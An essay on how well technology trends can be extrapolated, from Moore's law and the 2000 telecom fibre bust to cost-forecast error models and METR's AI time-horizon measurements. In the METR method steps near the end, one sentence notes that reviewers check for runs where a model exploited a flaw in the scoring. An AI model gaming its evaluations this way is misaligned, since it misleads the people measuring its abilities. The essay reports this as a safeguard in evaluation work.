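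Even so, few companies could keep paying. More than two dozen of them made 130-nanometre chips in the early 2000s. GlobalFoundries, one of the last to drop out, abandoned its 7-nanometre process in 2018, which left only TSMC, Samsung and Intel making the most advanced chips. All three buy their extreme ultraviolet lithography machines from one supplier, ASML of the Netherlands.

With so few companies, the industry has less protection if one of them fails or if several fail for the same reason. When Intel's 10-nanometre process ran about three years late, TSMC and Samsung carried on, much as the Japanese companies had with the 64-kilobit chip. A similar failure at TSMC today would leave two possible replacements, and a failure at ASML would leave none.

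The amount of research behind each generation rose as well. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Their calculation starts from an identity:

growth rate of density = research productivity × effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing the relevant companies' research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. It assumes that chip density doubled every two years throughout, so the growth rate is constant. That rate equals research productivity times the effective number of researchers, so if the number rose 18-fold, productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its old level.

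The data run from 1971 to 2014, a span of 43 years and about 21.5 doublings of density. Research effort rose 18-fold over that time, growing by about 7% a year and doubling every ten years. Each doubling of density therefore took about 14% more research than the one before.

The 14% increase compounds. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level while each doubling still needed 14% more work than the last, density would have doubled only about ten times by 2014. It would have risen roughly a thousandfold instead of 3 million-fold, and the next doubling would have taken about eight years. By this estimate, about half of the doublings depended on the industry's ability to hire more researchers.

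Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, responding to an earlier version of the estimate that had a factor of 25, objects to the word "harder" and argues that constant exponential growth is a strange baseline. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds about 32 million times as much density as the first. It is hardly surprising that this takes 25 times as many people. By the same reasoning, the 2020 figures imply that each researcher in 2014 added about 165,000 times as much density as a researcher in 1971.

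The objection to the wording is fair, because the same data can show productivity falling 18-fold or rising 165,000-fold, depending on how productivity is defined. It matters less for forecasting, because extrapolating Moore's law assumes constant percentage growth, and a forecaster needs to know how fast research must expand to sustain that growth.

The estimate has weaknesses, though. Chip companies also do research on circuit design, power use and software, and it is hard to decide how much of their spending to count towards density. Rivals repeat one another's work, so some of the growth in researchers may be due to more competition rather than harder problems. The basic pattern is still quite robust. According to Nintil, a blog that examines the paper, a later study applied the method outside the United States and found the same decline in research productivity.

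### Trenches and shared equipment

A computer owner can buy a faster processor and benefit the same day, but Nielsen pointed out that a faster internet connection also depends on telecoms companies digging up streets and installing shared equipment.

Much of the expense of laying optical fibre is in digging the trench, so companies put in far more than they needed. Carriers often buried four pipes and pulled fibre through only one, as Odlyzko (2023) explained in a reply on a mailing list for network operators. Once the fibre is there, a company can multiply its capacity by changing the equipment at the ends, without digging again.

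Such upgrades are cheap per customer on a route between two cities because millions of people share the cost, but a single household must cover the cost of the last stretch to its house. During the 1990s, capacity between cities therefore grew enormously while most homes still used telephone modems. Odlyzko lists this "last mile" gap among the facts that investors in long-distance fibre ignored. Another was that buried fibre provides no bandwidth until a company buys equipment to send light through it.

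Better technology also brought chip makers repeat sales, because new chips made old ones obsolete. In fibre networks, better equipment raised the capacity of every strand already buried, which made new cables harder to sell.

### Traffic that doubled every 100 days

In 1995 and 1996, as the web spread, internet traffic doubled every three or four months. Growth then slowed to about 100% a year, the rate of the early 1990s, but people kept citing the 1995–96 rate.

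Few people could check claims about internet traffic growth after 1994. Until the end of that year, the US government paid for the internet's main network and published its traffic figures. Competing companies then carried the traffic and kept their figures secret. Hecht explains in *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* that no carrier knew the total or how fast its rivals were growing.

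The Commerce Department's 1998 report gave the claim official standing. One passage attributed it to UUNET, a large internet carrier owned by WorldCom, and called it an estimate, but the introduction stated it as fact: "Traffic on the Internet has been doubling every 100 days."

In *off-topic*, a query to the same mailing list, Odlyzko traced the attribution to a paper by the software company Inktomi, which cited Mike O'Dell of UUNET. But O'Dell said at Stanford in May 2000 that UUNET's capacity was doubling every four months, and in an email at the end of that year he wrote that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold. It seems that, at least by 1998, UUNET's figures described capacity and listeners mistook them for traffic. The mistake was self-reinforcing, because believing the figure would lead a carrier to build faster, and its growing capacity would then seem to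 confirm the figure.

Simple arithmetic refuted the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. The main US network carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Odlyzko calculated that six years of such growth would have multiplied this about 17 million-fold. Even with a generous estimate of 500 million users, each would have averaged 1.5 Mbps, day and night. Most users had modems that reached 28 kbps at best and used them for less than an hour a day.

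He also had direct measurements of traffic from the United States to SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, which grew by 88% a year between May 1996 and February 2001. The link was badly congested in late 1998, when SWITCH tripled its capacity from 8 to 24 Mbps. If congestion had been holding back demand, traffic should have jumped, but it rose only briefly and then returned to its usual growth rate. That is good evidence against one of the boom's slogans, "build it and they will come", though academic users may not have behaved like everyone else.

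Some experts argued for faster growth. Lawrence Roberts, a pioneer of the internet's predecessor, the Arpanet, claimed that traffic had grown fourfold in a year by mid-2001 and would keep growing at that rate through 2008. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, thought growth had been closer to 80% to 100%, according to Caslon, an online guide to networks. Nobody could completely settle how fast traffic was growing while the companies withheld their data.

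In 1998 Coffman and Odlyzko extrapolated from a measured growth rate of about 100% a year and predicted that data traffic in the United States would overtake voice traffic around 2002. Odlyzko later estimated that it did so in 2001 or 2002.

### The fibre boom and the crash

In late 2000, James Crowe, the head of the carrier Level 3, told financial analysts that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fibre in the United States could not possibly keep up. Investors who believed traffic was growing this fast thought the world was about to run out of bandwidth.

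Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* compares the growth of supply and demand from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001. Companies increased the length of long-distance fibre about fivefold, and equipment that sent more wavelengths of light through each strand raised the capacity of a strand about a hundredfold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

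Demand grew so little partly because the internet was still a small part of the network. Odlyzko's figures for 1997 show the effect if each part keeps its growth rate for four years:

| Type of traffic | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size at end of 2001 (all traffic in 1997 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Private data networks | 45% | 40% | 173 |
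| Voice | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

The total agrees with the fourfold growth that Odlyzko reports. If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, as the builders believed, it would have grown about 25,000-fold in four years, to some 2,500 times the size of the entire 1997 network. Even a 500-fold increase in capacity would then have been far too small, so their plans followed logically from that belief.

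A second error Odlyzko identifies was applying the internet's supposed growth rate to the whole network. In 1997, most of the bandwidth carried telephone calls and companies' private data, which nobody had claimed were doubling every few months.

The engineers delivered what the plans required. By 1998 Lucent was preparing equipment that sent 10 Gbps on each of 40 wavelengths, for a total of 400 Gbps per fibre. A few years earlier, a fibre on the busiest routes had carried 2.5 Gbps, 160 times less. Hecht describes a March 2001 conference where Alcatel reported sending 3 Tbps through 7,380 kilometres of fibre, far enough to cross the Atlantic. In mid-2003 all transatlantic internet traffic averaged 70 Gbps, and one such fibre could have carried more than 40 times as much.

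*Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) dates the telecom crash to 2000, when investors realised that the capacity in place and under construction greatly exceeded demand. JDS Uniphase, which made optical components, fell from a peak value of $181 billion that summer to a few billion. Nortel shares worth $1,000 in September 2000 were worth $72 a year later. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12 billion of debt. The carrier 360networks spent $850 million on a transatlantic cable that later sold for $18 million, according to slides from the University of Minnesota (2005).

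TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) quotes Odlyzko's estimate that unnecessary networks wasted $150 billion in the United States and another $50 billion elsewhere. The false growth rate contributed to this waste, as did easy borrowing, rising share prices throughout the technology industry, and accounting fraud at WorldCom. Total revenue from telecoms services kept rising through the crash, which mostly hurt equipment suppliers and the companies that had built too much. Odlyzko concludes that "technology successfully met the challenge posed by unrealistic business plans".

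Global Crossing is the most instructive of these failures because it predicted the growth rate correctly. Odlyzko learned from lawsuits after the crash that its business plan had assumed traffic would double every year, which it did. The company also assumed that rivals would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. Rivals got these without difficulty, and many entered the market because they believed traffic was growing ten times as fast. Their cables lowered the price Global Crossing could charge for capacity, and its expansion into land networks added to its losses.

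Odlyzko thinks much of the fibre laid around 2000 probably never carried any traffic, because better fibre soon came on the market. Some carriers later ran the new fibre through conduits they had left empty, so at least part of the digging paid off for the owners at that time.

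## How large the errors of extrapolation are

Moore's law and Nielsen's law are unusually famous and long-lasting trends, so they are poor evidence of how far trend forecasts usually go wrong. Researchers, many of them at the Santa Fe Institute and the University of Oxford, have tested simple forecasts on dozens of technologies. They found that exponential improvement is common, though rarely as fast as in computing, and that forecast errors grow with time in a fairly regular way. Even for transistor costs, which fell unusually steadily, a ten-year forecast is uncertain by a factor of three or four.

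### How unusual the two trends are

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) uses patent data to estimate how fast 1,757 technologies improve. More than 60% of them improve by less than 12.5% a year, and about 83% by less than 25%. Moore's law (41% a year) and Nielsen's law (50%) are therefore both in roughly the fastest sixth. A technology that improves by 12.5% a year gets three times better in a decade, compared with 32 times under Moore's law.

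These rates are inferred from patents, not measured, and some look doubtful, including the highest, 229% a year for a category of network software. But other researchers found a similar spread in actual cost data, with many technologies improving slowly and a few very quickly.

Exponential improvement also occurs outside computing. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) reports that the costs of products as ordinary as beer fell roughly exponentially, though much more slowly. It gives this as evidence against Bill Gates's remark that such improvement "is rare" and that computers have spoiled people.

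### Costs as a random walk

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) is the most useful study for judging forecast errors. Farmer and Lafond gathered 66 yearly cost series, for products from transistors and hard disks to milk and industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant fall. They used whatever data they could find. Many of the chemical series, for instance, stop around 1970 because they come from a book that a consulting firm published in 1972.

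Their model has two parts. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

log cost next year = log cost this year + drift + shock

The volatility, K, is the standard deviation of the shocks, or their typical size. With natural logarithms, a drift of −0.50 multiplies the cost by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, each year, so the cost falls by 39% a year.

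Many forecasters fit a straight line to the logarithms of a technology's cost and treat each year's distance from the line as temporary. If a shortage raises the cost to 20% above the line, they predict that it will return to the line the next year. In Farmer and Lafond's model, which is a random walk, the cost resumes its usual decline from the new, higher level. Shocks therefore accumulate, and the cost can move far from its old trend. On average, the model's forecasts were more accurate than the fitted line's, especially over short periods.

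A forecaster who accepts this model starts from the latest figure rather than the trend line. For Nielsen's connections, the latest figure is 58 Mbps in 2013, and the trend line runs through the speed of his 1984 modem.

The starting year still matters for the growth rate, though. The estimated drift is the average of the yearly changes, and when they are added up all the intermediate values cancel:

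estimated drift = (last log cost − first log cost) / number of years

The calculation uses only the first and last data points, so Nielsen's growth rate depended heavily on whether the first was his 1984 modem or his 1996 ISDN line.

### The error formula

Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from m years of data and forecasts t years ahead. If the shocks in different years are independent, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the cost is

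K² × (t + t²/m)

The t inside the brackets comes from future shocks. Each year adds K² to the expected squared error, so t years add t × K². Because some of these shocks cancel out, this part of the error grows only with the square root of time, but no amount of past data can remove it.

The t²/m term comes from not knowing the true drift. Averaging m years of shocks leaves an expected squared error of K²/m in the estimated drift. The forecast repeats this error every year, so after t years the error is t times as large and its square is t² times as large. More data reduces this term, but the term grows faster than the one from future shocks and exceeds it once the forecast covers more years than the data. In 1965 Moore forecast ten years ahead from six years of history, so t was 10 and t²/m was 16.7. By this formula, most of his expected squared error came from uncertainty about the drift.

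The cost of a transistor had a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24. With ten years of data and a forecast ten years ahead, the central forecast is e^(−5), or about 1/148 of the starting cost. The standard error is

0.24 × √(10 + 100/10) = 1.07

in natural logarithms, which is a factor of e^1.07, or 2.9. About two thirds of outcomes should fall within that factor of the central forecast, so between 1/434 and 1/51 of the starting cost.

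Treating each year's shock as independent is too optimistic, because shocks in neighbouring years tend to resemble each other (autocorrelation). A year of unusually fast progress is more likely to be followed by another fast year than by a slow one, so the shocks cancel out less and add up to larger errors. Farmer and Lafond model this by adding a fraction θ of each year's shock to the next year's. They found that θ = 0.63 matched the errors across all their technologies, which nearly doubles the expected squared error of long-range forecasts.

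| Years ahead | Central forecast of transistor cost | Error factor, independent shocks | Error factor, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1/12 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1/148 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 1/22,000 | 6.4 | 12 |

(All rows assume ten years of data. The error factors are for one standard deviation.)

The errors look less alarming when expressed in years. At a drift of −0.50, a cost forecast that is 2.9 times too high or too low is off by about two years. One that is wrong by a factor of 4.2 is off by nearly three years, similar to the three-year gap between the two projections of Nielsen's law.

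For slower technologies, by contrast, a forecast can be fairly close on the level but years off on the date. Solar panels had a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. Under the same assumptions, with independent shocks, a ten-year forecast of their cost has an error factor of only 2.0, but the date at which they reach a given price is uncertain by almost seven years. Whether a trend is predictable therefore depends partly on whether one needs the level or the date.

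The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows K. Estimating K from m years of data multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which doubles it when m is 5. This has little effect for the transistor, because K is estimated from 38 years of data.

### Testing the formula on the past

A hindcast is a forecast made from a past date, using only the data available then, and compared with what happened. Farmer and Lafond took six consecutive years of a cost series, which give five yearly changes, and forecast every later year in the series. Then they moved the window forward by a year and repeated this. This gave 8,212 possible forecasts, of which they used the 6,391 that were for no more than 20 years ahead.

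The 8,212 forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because overlapping windows produce similar errors. Long series also produce many more forecasts than short ones. By Farmer and Lafond's counting formula, the 79-year series for American milk alone supplies 2,701 forecasts, about a third of the total. Limiting the forecasts to 20 years cuts its share to a fifth. They dealt with the overlap by generating thousands of artificial datasets with the same structure, and report that giving each technology equal weight did not change the overall picture.

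Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts. Without autocorrelation, the predicted squared errors were too small by a factor of about two. Farmer and Lafond chose the autocorrelation parameter, 0.63, to fit the errors, so the good match is partly built in. A direct estimate from the individual series gave only about 0.25. Still, a single value fitted the errors of forecasts 1 to 20 years ahead for dozens of technologies, which was not guaranteed.

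In this sample, forecasts improved as they used more years of past data, up to 16 years, the longest period tested. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias, but beyond that costs fell somewhat more slowly than forecast. Few series were long enough to test these longer forecasts, so the evidence for this is weaker, but it suggests that trends are more likely to slow down than to speed up.

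Faster-improving technologies were also more volatile. A straight line fits the relationship well:

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly improvement

where the improvement is the drift without its minus sign. Farmer and Lafond offer two possible reasons, that investors accept more risk in return for faster progress or that fast progress magnifies fluctuations, but they had no reason to expect the pattern in advance.

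Transistors had a volatility of 0.24, well below the 0.40 that the line predicts for their rate of improvement. A volatility of 0.40 would have raised their ten-year error factor from 2.9 to 6.0, even with independent shocks. DRAM, a type of memory chip, improved almost as fast as transistors and had a volatility of 0.38. Moore's law was therefore unusually steady for such a fast trend, and people who use it as their model should expect larger errors when they extrapolate other fast trends.

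### The technologies that were left out

Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 series because they showed no statistically significant fall in cost. They dropped six of the ten energy series but none of the four for computer hardware and lasers. Some of the dropped series are commodities, such as corn and crude oil, which nobody would expect to follow Moore's law. Nuclear power is more instructive because it was a new technology with strong backing, yet its cost in this series rose by about 14% a year.

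Solar panels and nuclear power both came into use in the late 1950s. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and 82 cents in 2013. Over a similar period, the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States roughly doubled or tripled, and for decades experts' forecasts were too low by a factor of about three. Farmer and Lafond use this to argue for extrapolation over expert opinion. The argument is reasonable, since extending nuclear power's own cost trend would at least not have predicted a fall.

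Dropping the 13 series is less of a problem for the claim that existing trends continue than for any claim that technologies generally improve. The hindcasts show how far a forecast is likely to miss when a technology's cost has been falling, but they don't estimate the chance that a new technology's cost will start to fall.

Farmer and Lafond also applied their selection test to each whole series, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. A technology that improved for a decade and then got worse could fail the test, which would remove its large forecast errors from the sample. The test also favours steady trends over erratic ones. The costs of Brazilian ethanol and geothermal electricity both fell by about 5% a year, but ethanol's were about ten times as volatile, and only geothermal electricity stayed in the sample.

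Somewhat reassuringly, Nagy and colleagues did not require a significant fall in cost for a series to enter their sample. Refined cane sugar, one of the series that Farmer and Lafond dropped, was in the sample and was among the easiest to forecast.

The formula is also little guide to a trend that stops because its cause has gone. If Google's figures are right, the cost of a transistor hardly fell between about 2012 and 2023. Applied in 2012 with the values above, the model would have predicted a fall to about 1/245 of the 2012 level by 2023. If the cost had not fallen at all, the error would be about 3.6 standard deviations, even after allowing for autocorrelation. Under the model, the chance of an error that large in that direction is less than one in a thousand. This is a rough check, since Google's figures are disputed and progress may already have slowed before 2012. Still, the model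 treats such a stall as almost impossible, probably because it leaves out the physics and the rising cost of factories.

Farmer and Lafond accept that trends sometimes break. The forecast errors they measured include several breaks, and they conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is convincing as an average over many technologies, but it is less helpful to someone who is forecasting a single trend and has a specific reason to think it may end.

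### Time or production

So far the forecasts have used only the calendar. Wright's law uses cumulative production instead. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying aircraft factories. In symbols,

cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

where B is a constant, so each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). For transistors w is about 0.85, and each doubling cut the cost by about 44%. For solar panels it is 0.38, which gives a cut of 23%.

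The usual explanation is that workers and managers learn by making things. If so, a government or company could speed up progress by buying more. If progress depends only on time, extra orders would not speed it up.

Nagy and colleagues tested how well Wright's law, a time trend and four other formulas predicted later data from earlier data for 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Wright's law predicted best, with the time trend close behind. A formula based on each year's output, which represents economies of scale, did worse over short periods. Another, which combined time and cumulative production, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they removed it from the comparison. The choice of formula mattered little, because forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

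Devendra Sahal pointed out the reason for this near-tie in 1979. If production grows exponentially, cumulative production does too, so a cost that falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production also falls by a fixed percentage each year. For transistors, cumulative production grew at a continuous rate of 0.58 a year, doubling about every 14 months. Multiplying 0.58 by 0.85, the exponent relating cost to cumulative production, gives a yearly decline of 0.49, which is almost exactly the measured drift, so both laws fit the data.

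Moore's law and Wright's law could give different forecasts when production fluctuates, but cumulative production smooths out the fluctuations. Suppose output has grown by 10% a year for decades, so that a year's output equals about 10% of everything made before. If a recession then halves output for a year, the cumulative total still rises by about 5%. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) works out this effect mathematically and tests both laws on 51 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law, even when given the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster has.

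*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) provides a better test, using American military production in the Second World War. This production depended on the needs of the battlefield far more than on prices. That removes a problem with ordinary data, where lower costs can cause higher sales instead of the other way round. Production also rose and then fell, so it did not simply increase with time. Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, entered production in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Output dropped sharply the next spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling.

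An analysis of several datasets, including one with costs for more than 500 products, attributed about half of the fall in cost to production experience and half to the passage of time. The split varied a lot between products. This is good evidence that production matters, but "time" here covers every improvement that didn't depend on how many units of a particular product a factory had made, such as better methods borrowed from other industries.

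An even split would make a large difference to a forecast if production stopped growing. If yearly transistor output stayed constant for ten years instead of continuing to rise, cumulative production would grow about ninefold instead of more than 300-fold. If an even split applied to transistors, their cost would then fall to about 1/31 of its starting value instead of 1/148.

Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, take the opposite view, that the time trend is fundamental. In 28 areas of technology, performance rose exponentially with time but was only weakly related to the number of patents, their measure of effort. They call Wright's law a "shadow" of Moore's law where progress comes from new designs, and think it more relevant to a single design made in one factory. Patents are a crude measure, since they leave out most production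 experience and much research. But the distinction between a series of new designs and a single design is useful, and it fits the wartime results, which mostly concern the cost of making particular products. Moore's law describes a long succession of new designs, so the wartime split may not apply to it.

### Newer tests

Much of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of their work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET Oxford). The studies of 51, 53 and 62 technologies drew mainly on the same Santa Fe database, so they do not independently confirm each other. According to INET Oxford, a new Oxford programme will extend the approach to how fast AI tools spread and improve.

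M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used a separate dataset of about 1.74 million electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. The best available performance on measures such as memory speed improved mostly in jumps. For 29 measures studied in detail, they counted a year as an advance if the best performance rose by more than about 26%. About 78% of the bursts of progress lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year supplied 79% of the gain on average, compared with a third under perfectly steady growth. This difference is still large, although starting each period with an advance exaggerates it.

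A growth rate measured over two or three years can therefore depend mainly on whether a jump fell within them. The top speeds of internet plans behaved the same way. M'Hamdi and Jeong added data on competing manufacturers and the range of products on sale to their forecasts of advances in 204 measures, but these forecasts were no better than ones based on past performance alone. Nagy and colleagues likewise found that a more complicated formula need not forecast better. Neither result rules out that better information, such as engineers' knowledge of a coming obstacle, would help.

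The newest study, *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026), is about how widely people use a technology, not its cost or performance. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues fitted sigmoids to the spread of 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Sigmoids are S-shaped curves that look exponential at first, then slow and level off at a ceiling. The researchers' hindcasts were typically right to within a factor of two, even when they began at 5% of the final level and looked decades ahead.

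That is impressive, because an early sigmoid looks much like an exponential and gives little sign of where it will level off. However, all 120 technologies were mature, and a forecaster looking at an early-stage technology does not know whether it will mature. Some forecasts are also much more uncertain than the typical factor of two. For example, the 90% range for the electricity that solar power will supply in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, a 16-fold difference.

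## What AI trend lines measure

Moore counted the components on a chip, and Nielsen measured the speed of his own internet connection. AI progress has no equally obvious unit. Forecasters track the resources that go into a model, how efficiently developers use them, and what the finished model can do. The best-known chart of AI progress shows time horizons, which METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimates from models' performance on a fixed set of tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) contrasts this chart with Moore's law because the chart's vertical axis shows a statistical estimate rather than a direct physical measurement.

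### Compute, efficiency and test scores

Training compute is the closest AI equivalent of Moore's component count. Both are totals with no built-in maximum, and a company can raise either by spending more. Their shared weakness is that they measure what goes into a product rather than what its user can do with it. Spending is an even cruder measure, because the same sum buys more computing power each year.

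Researchers can't measure algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it by comparing how much compute an older and a newer model needed to reach the same performance. The result depends on the performance target they choose. Moore had a similar problem in 1975, when he measured the gains from larger chips and finer lines and attributed the remaining growth to "cleverness".

Researchers measure a model's abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with checkable answers. Scores are usually percentages, so they can't go above 100. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. A far better model could gain only two points on the first and none on the second. Forecasters also can't extend such scores very far ahead. As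 *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out, nobody has yet written tests that would challenge the AI of 2035, so there is no score to predict.

One way around this is to combine many tests into an index. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. Easy tests separate the older models, hard tests separate the newer ones, and the results of models that took both kinds make it possible to place all the models on one scale.

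The scale is arbitrary, though. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. This doesn't make Astra 1% more capable than Fable, since a different scale was used in the paper behind the index, where the expected score for 2028 was only about 4.4. A single number also hides differences between subjects. Astra scored a record 170 when Epoch counted only mathematics tests, but on software engineering it scored 164 and Fable scored 167.

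One measure can show progress speeding up while another measure of the same models does not. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text. They measure its success by the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. The loss is 1.39 if p is always a quarter and 0.69 if p is always a half, so better predictions mean a lower loss.

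OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's analysis of the figures. The loss has fallen roughly four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a change in trend at that time.

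METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output, such as written reasoning, and that improving at this can raise test scores without much change in loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, describes such a case, in which reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful attempts) greatly raised ECI scores but hardly changed the loss. A forecaster who followed only the loss would have missed that improvement. The indices alone would have shown nothing unusual in 2026.

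### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's measure has a unit that anyone can understand, an hour of skilled human work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it, and METR has kept the basic method since:

1. METR collects tasks with clear instructions and an automatic check for success. The version of January 2026 has 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from looking up a fact to about 30 hours of work.
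2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours give two hours. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate.
3. Each AI model attempts each task, usually six times, with software that lets it use tools. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring.
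4. METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
5. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and plots this time horizon against the model's release date on a logarithmic scale.

The curve in step 4 has a simple form. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h is the 50% time horizon, then

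ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the right-hand side is zero, so p is one half. Each doubling of task length lowers the left-hand side, the logarithm of the odds, by the same amount β.

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were about five times shorter than those at 50%, which implies a β of about 0.6. A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks and 20% of the time on ten-hour tasks. The same curve would put its 99% horizon at about 35 seconds, but that figure is only an extrapolation. There is no measured 99% horizon because, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

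The time horizon describes how long a task takes a person, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because many people or copies of a model could share them. The timed professionals also start each task without background knowledge of the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, who would need longer than someone who already knows it.

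A model with a two-hour horizon may succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. According to METR, OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the 60% or so they would expect if attempts were independent and the fitted curve gave the chance of success. Much of a model's success therefore depends on features of the task other than its length.

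### How much the doubling time depends on the tasks

METR originally found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Forecasters quickly began using this result. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

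In January 2026, METR expanded its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*). It then used the new suite to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The table shows how the doubling time changed and what each rate would mean for a forecast.

| Period and task suite | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
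|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, either suite | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 48-fold |
| Since 2023, old suite | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 99-fold |
| Since 2023, new suite | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 330-fold |
| Since 2024, old suite | 109 days | 10-fold | 1,060-fold |
| Since 2024, new suite | 89 days | 17-fold | 5,200-fold |

Under the new suite, the doubling time since 2023 is 130.8 days before rounding, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. This is about 20% shorter than under the old suite, which METR describes as 20% more rapid progress, but the number of doublings per year is 26% higher.

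The new suite raised the growth rate mainly by lowering the estimates for old models and raising those for new ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things. The growth rate for the period since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR could not retest the earliest models and used their old values.

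The effect resembles the redefinitions of Moore's law, in which people changed what they counted and kept the name. METR was more careful. It ran many of the same models on both suites and published both sets of results, so readers can see that the new tasks alone raise the forecast from 99-fold to 330-fold. Other evidence also supports a real acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, notes that Epoch's index, which draws on many other tests, also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024.

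Small details of the analysis also affect the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a curve-fitting mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

The measured times people take to complete tasks are another source of error. METR averages only successful attempts, leaving out people who spent hours on a task and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with the failures included, which raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor moves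 the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the longest human times would be too short compared with the rest, and growth would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test for this because METR has not released the necessary data.

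### When the tasks run out

Transistors can be counted the same way on Intel's first processor, which had 2,300, as on one with hundreds of billions. A set of tasks, however, can't measure further improvement well once models can do nearly all of them. METR's task suite reached this point within months of its expansion, when METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the new suite "nearly saturated".

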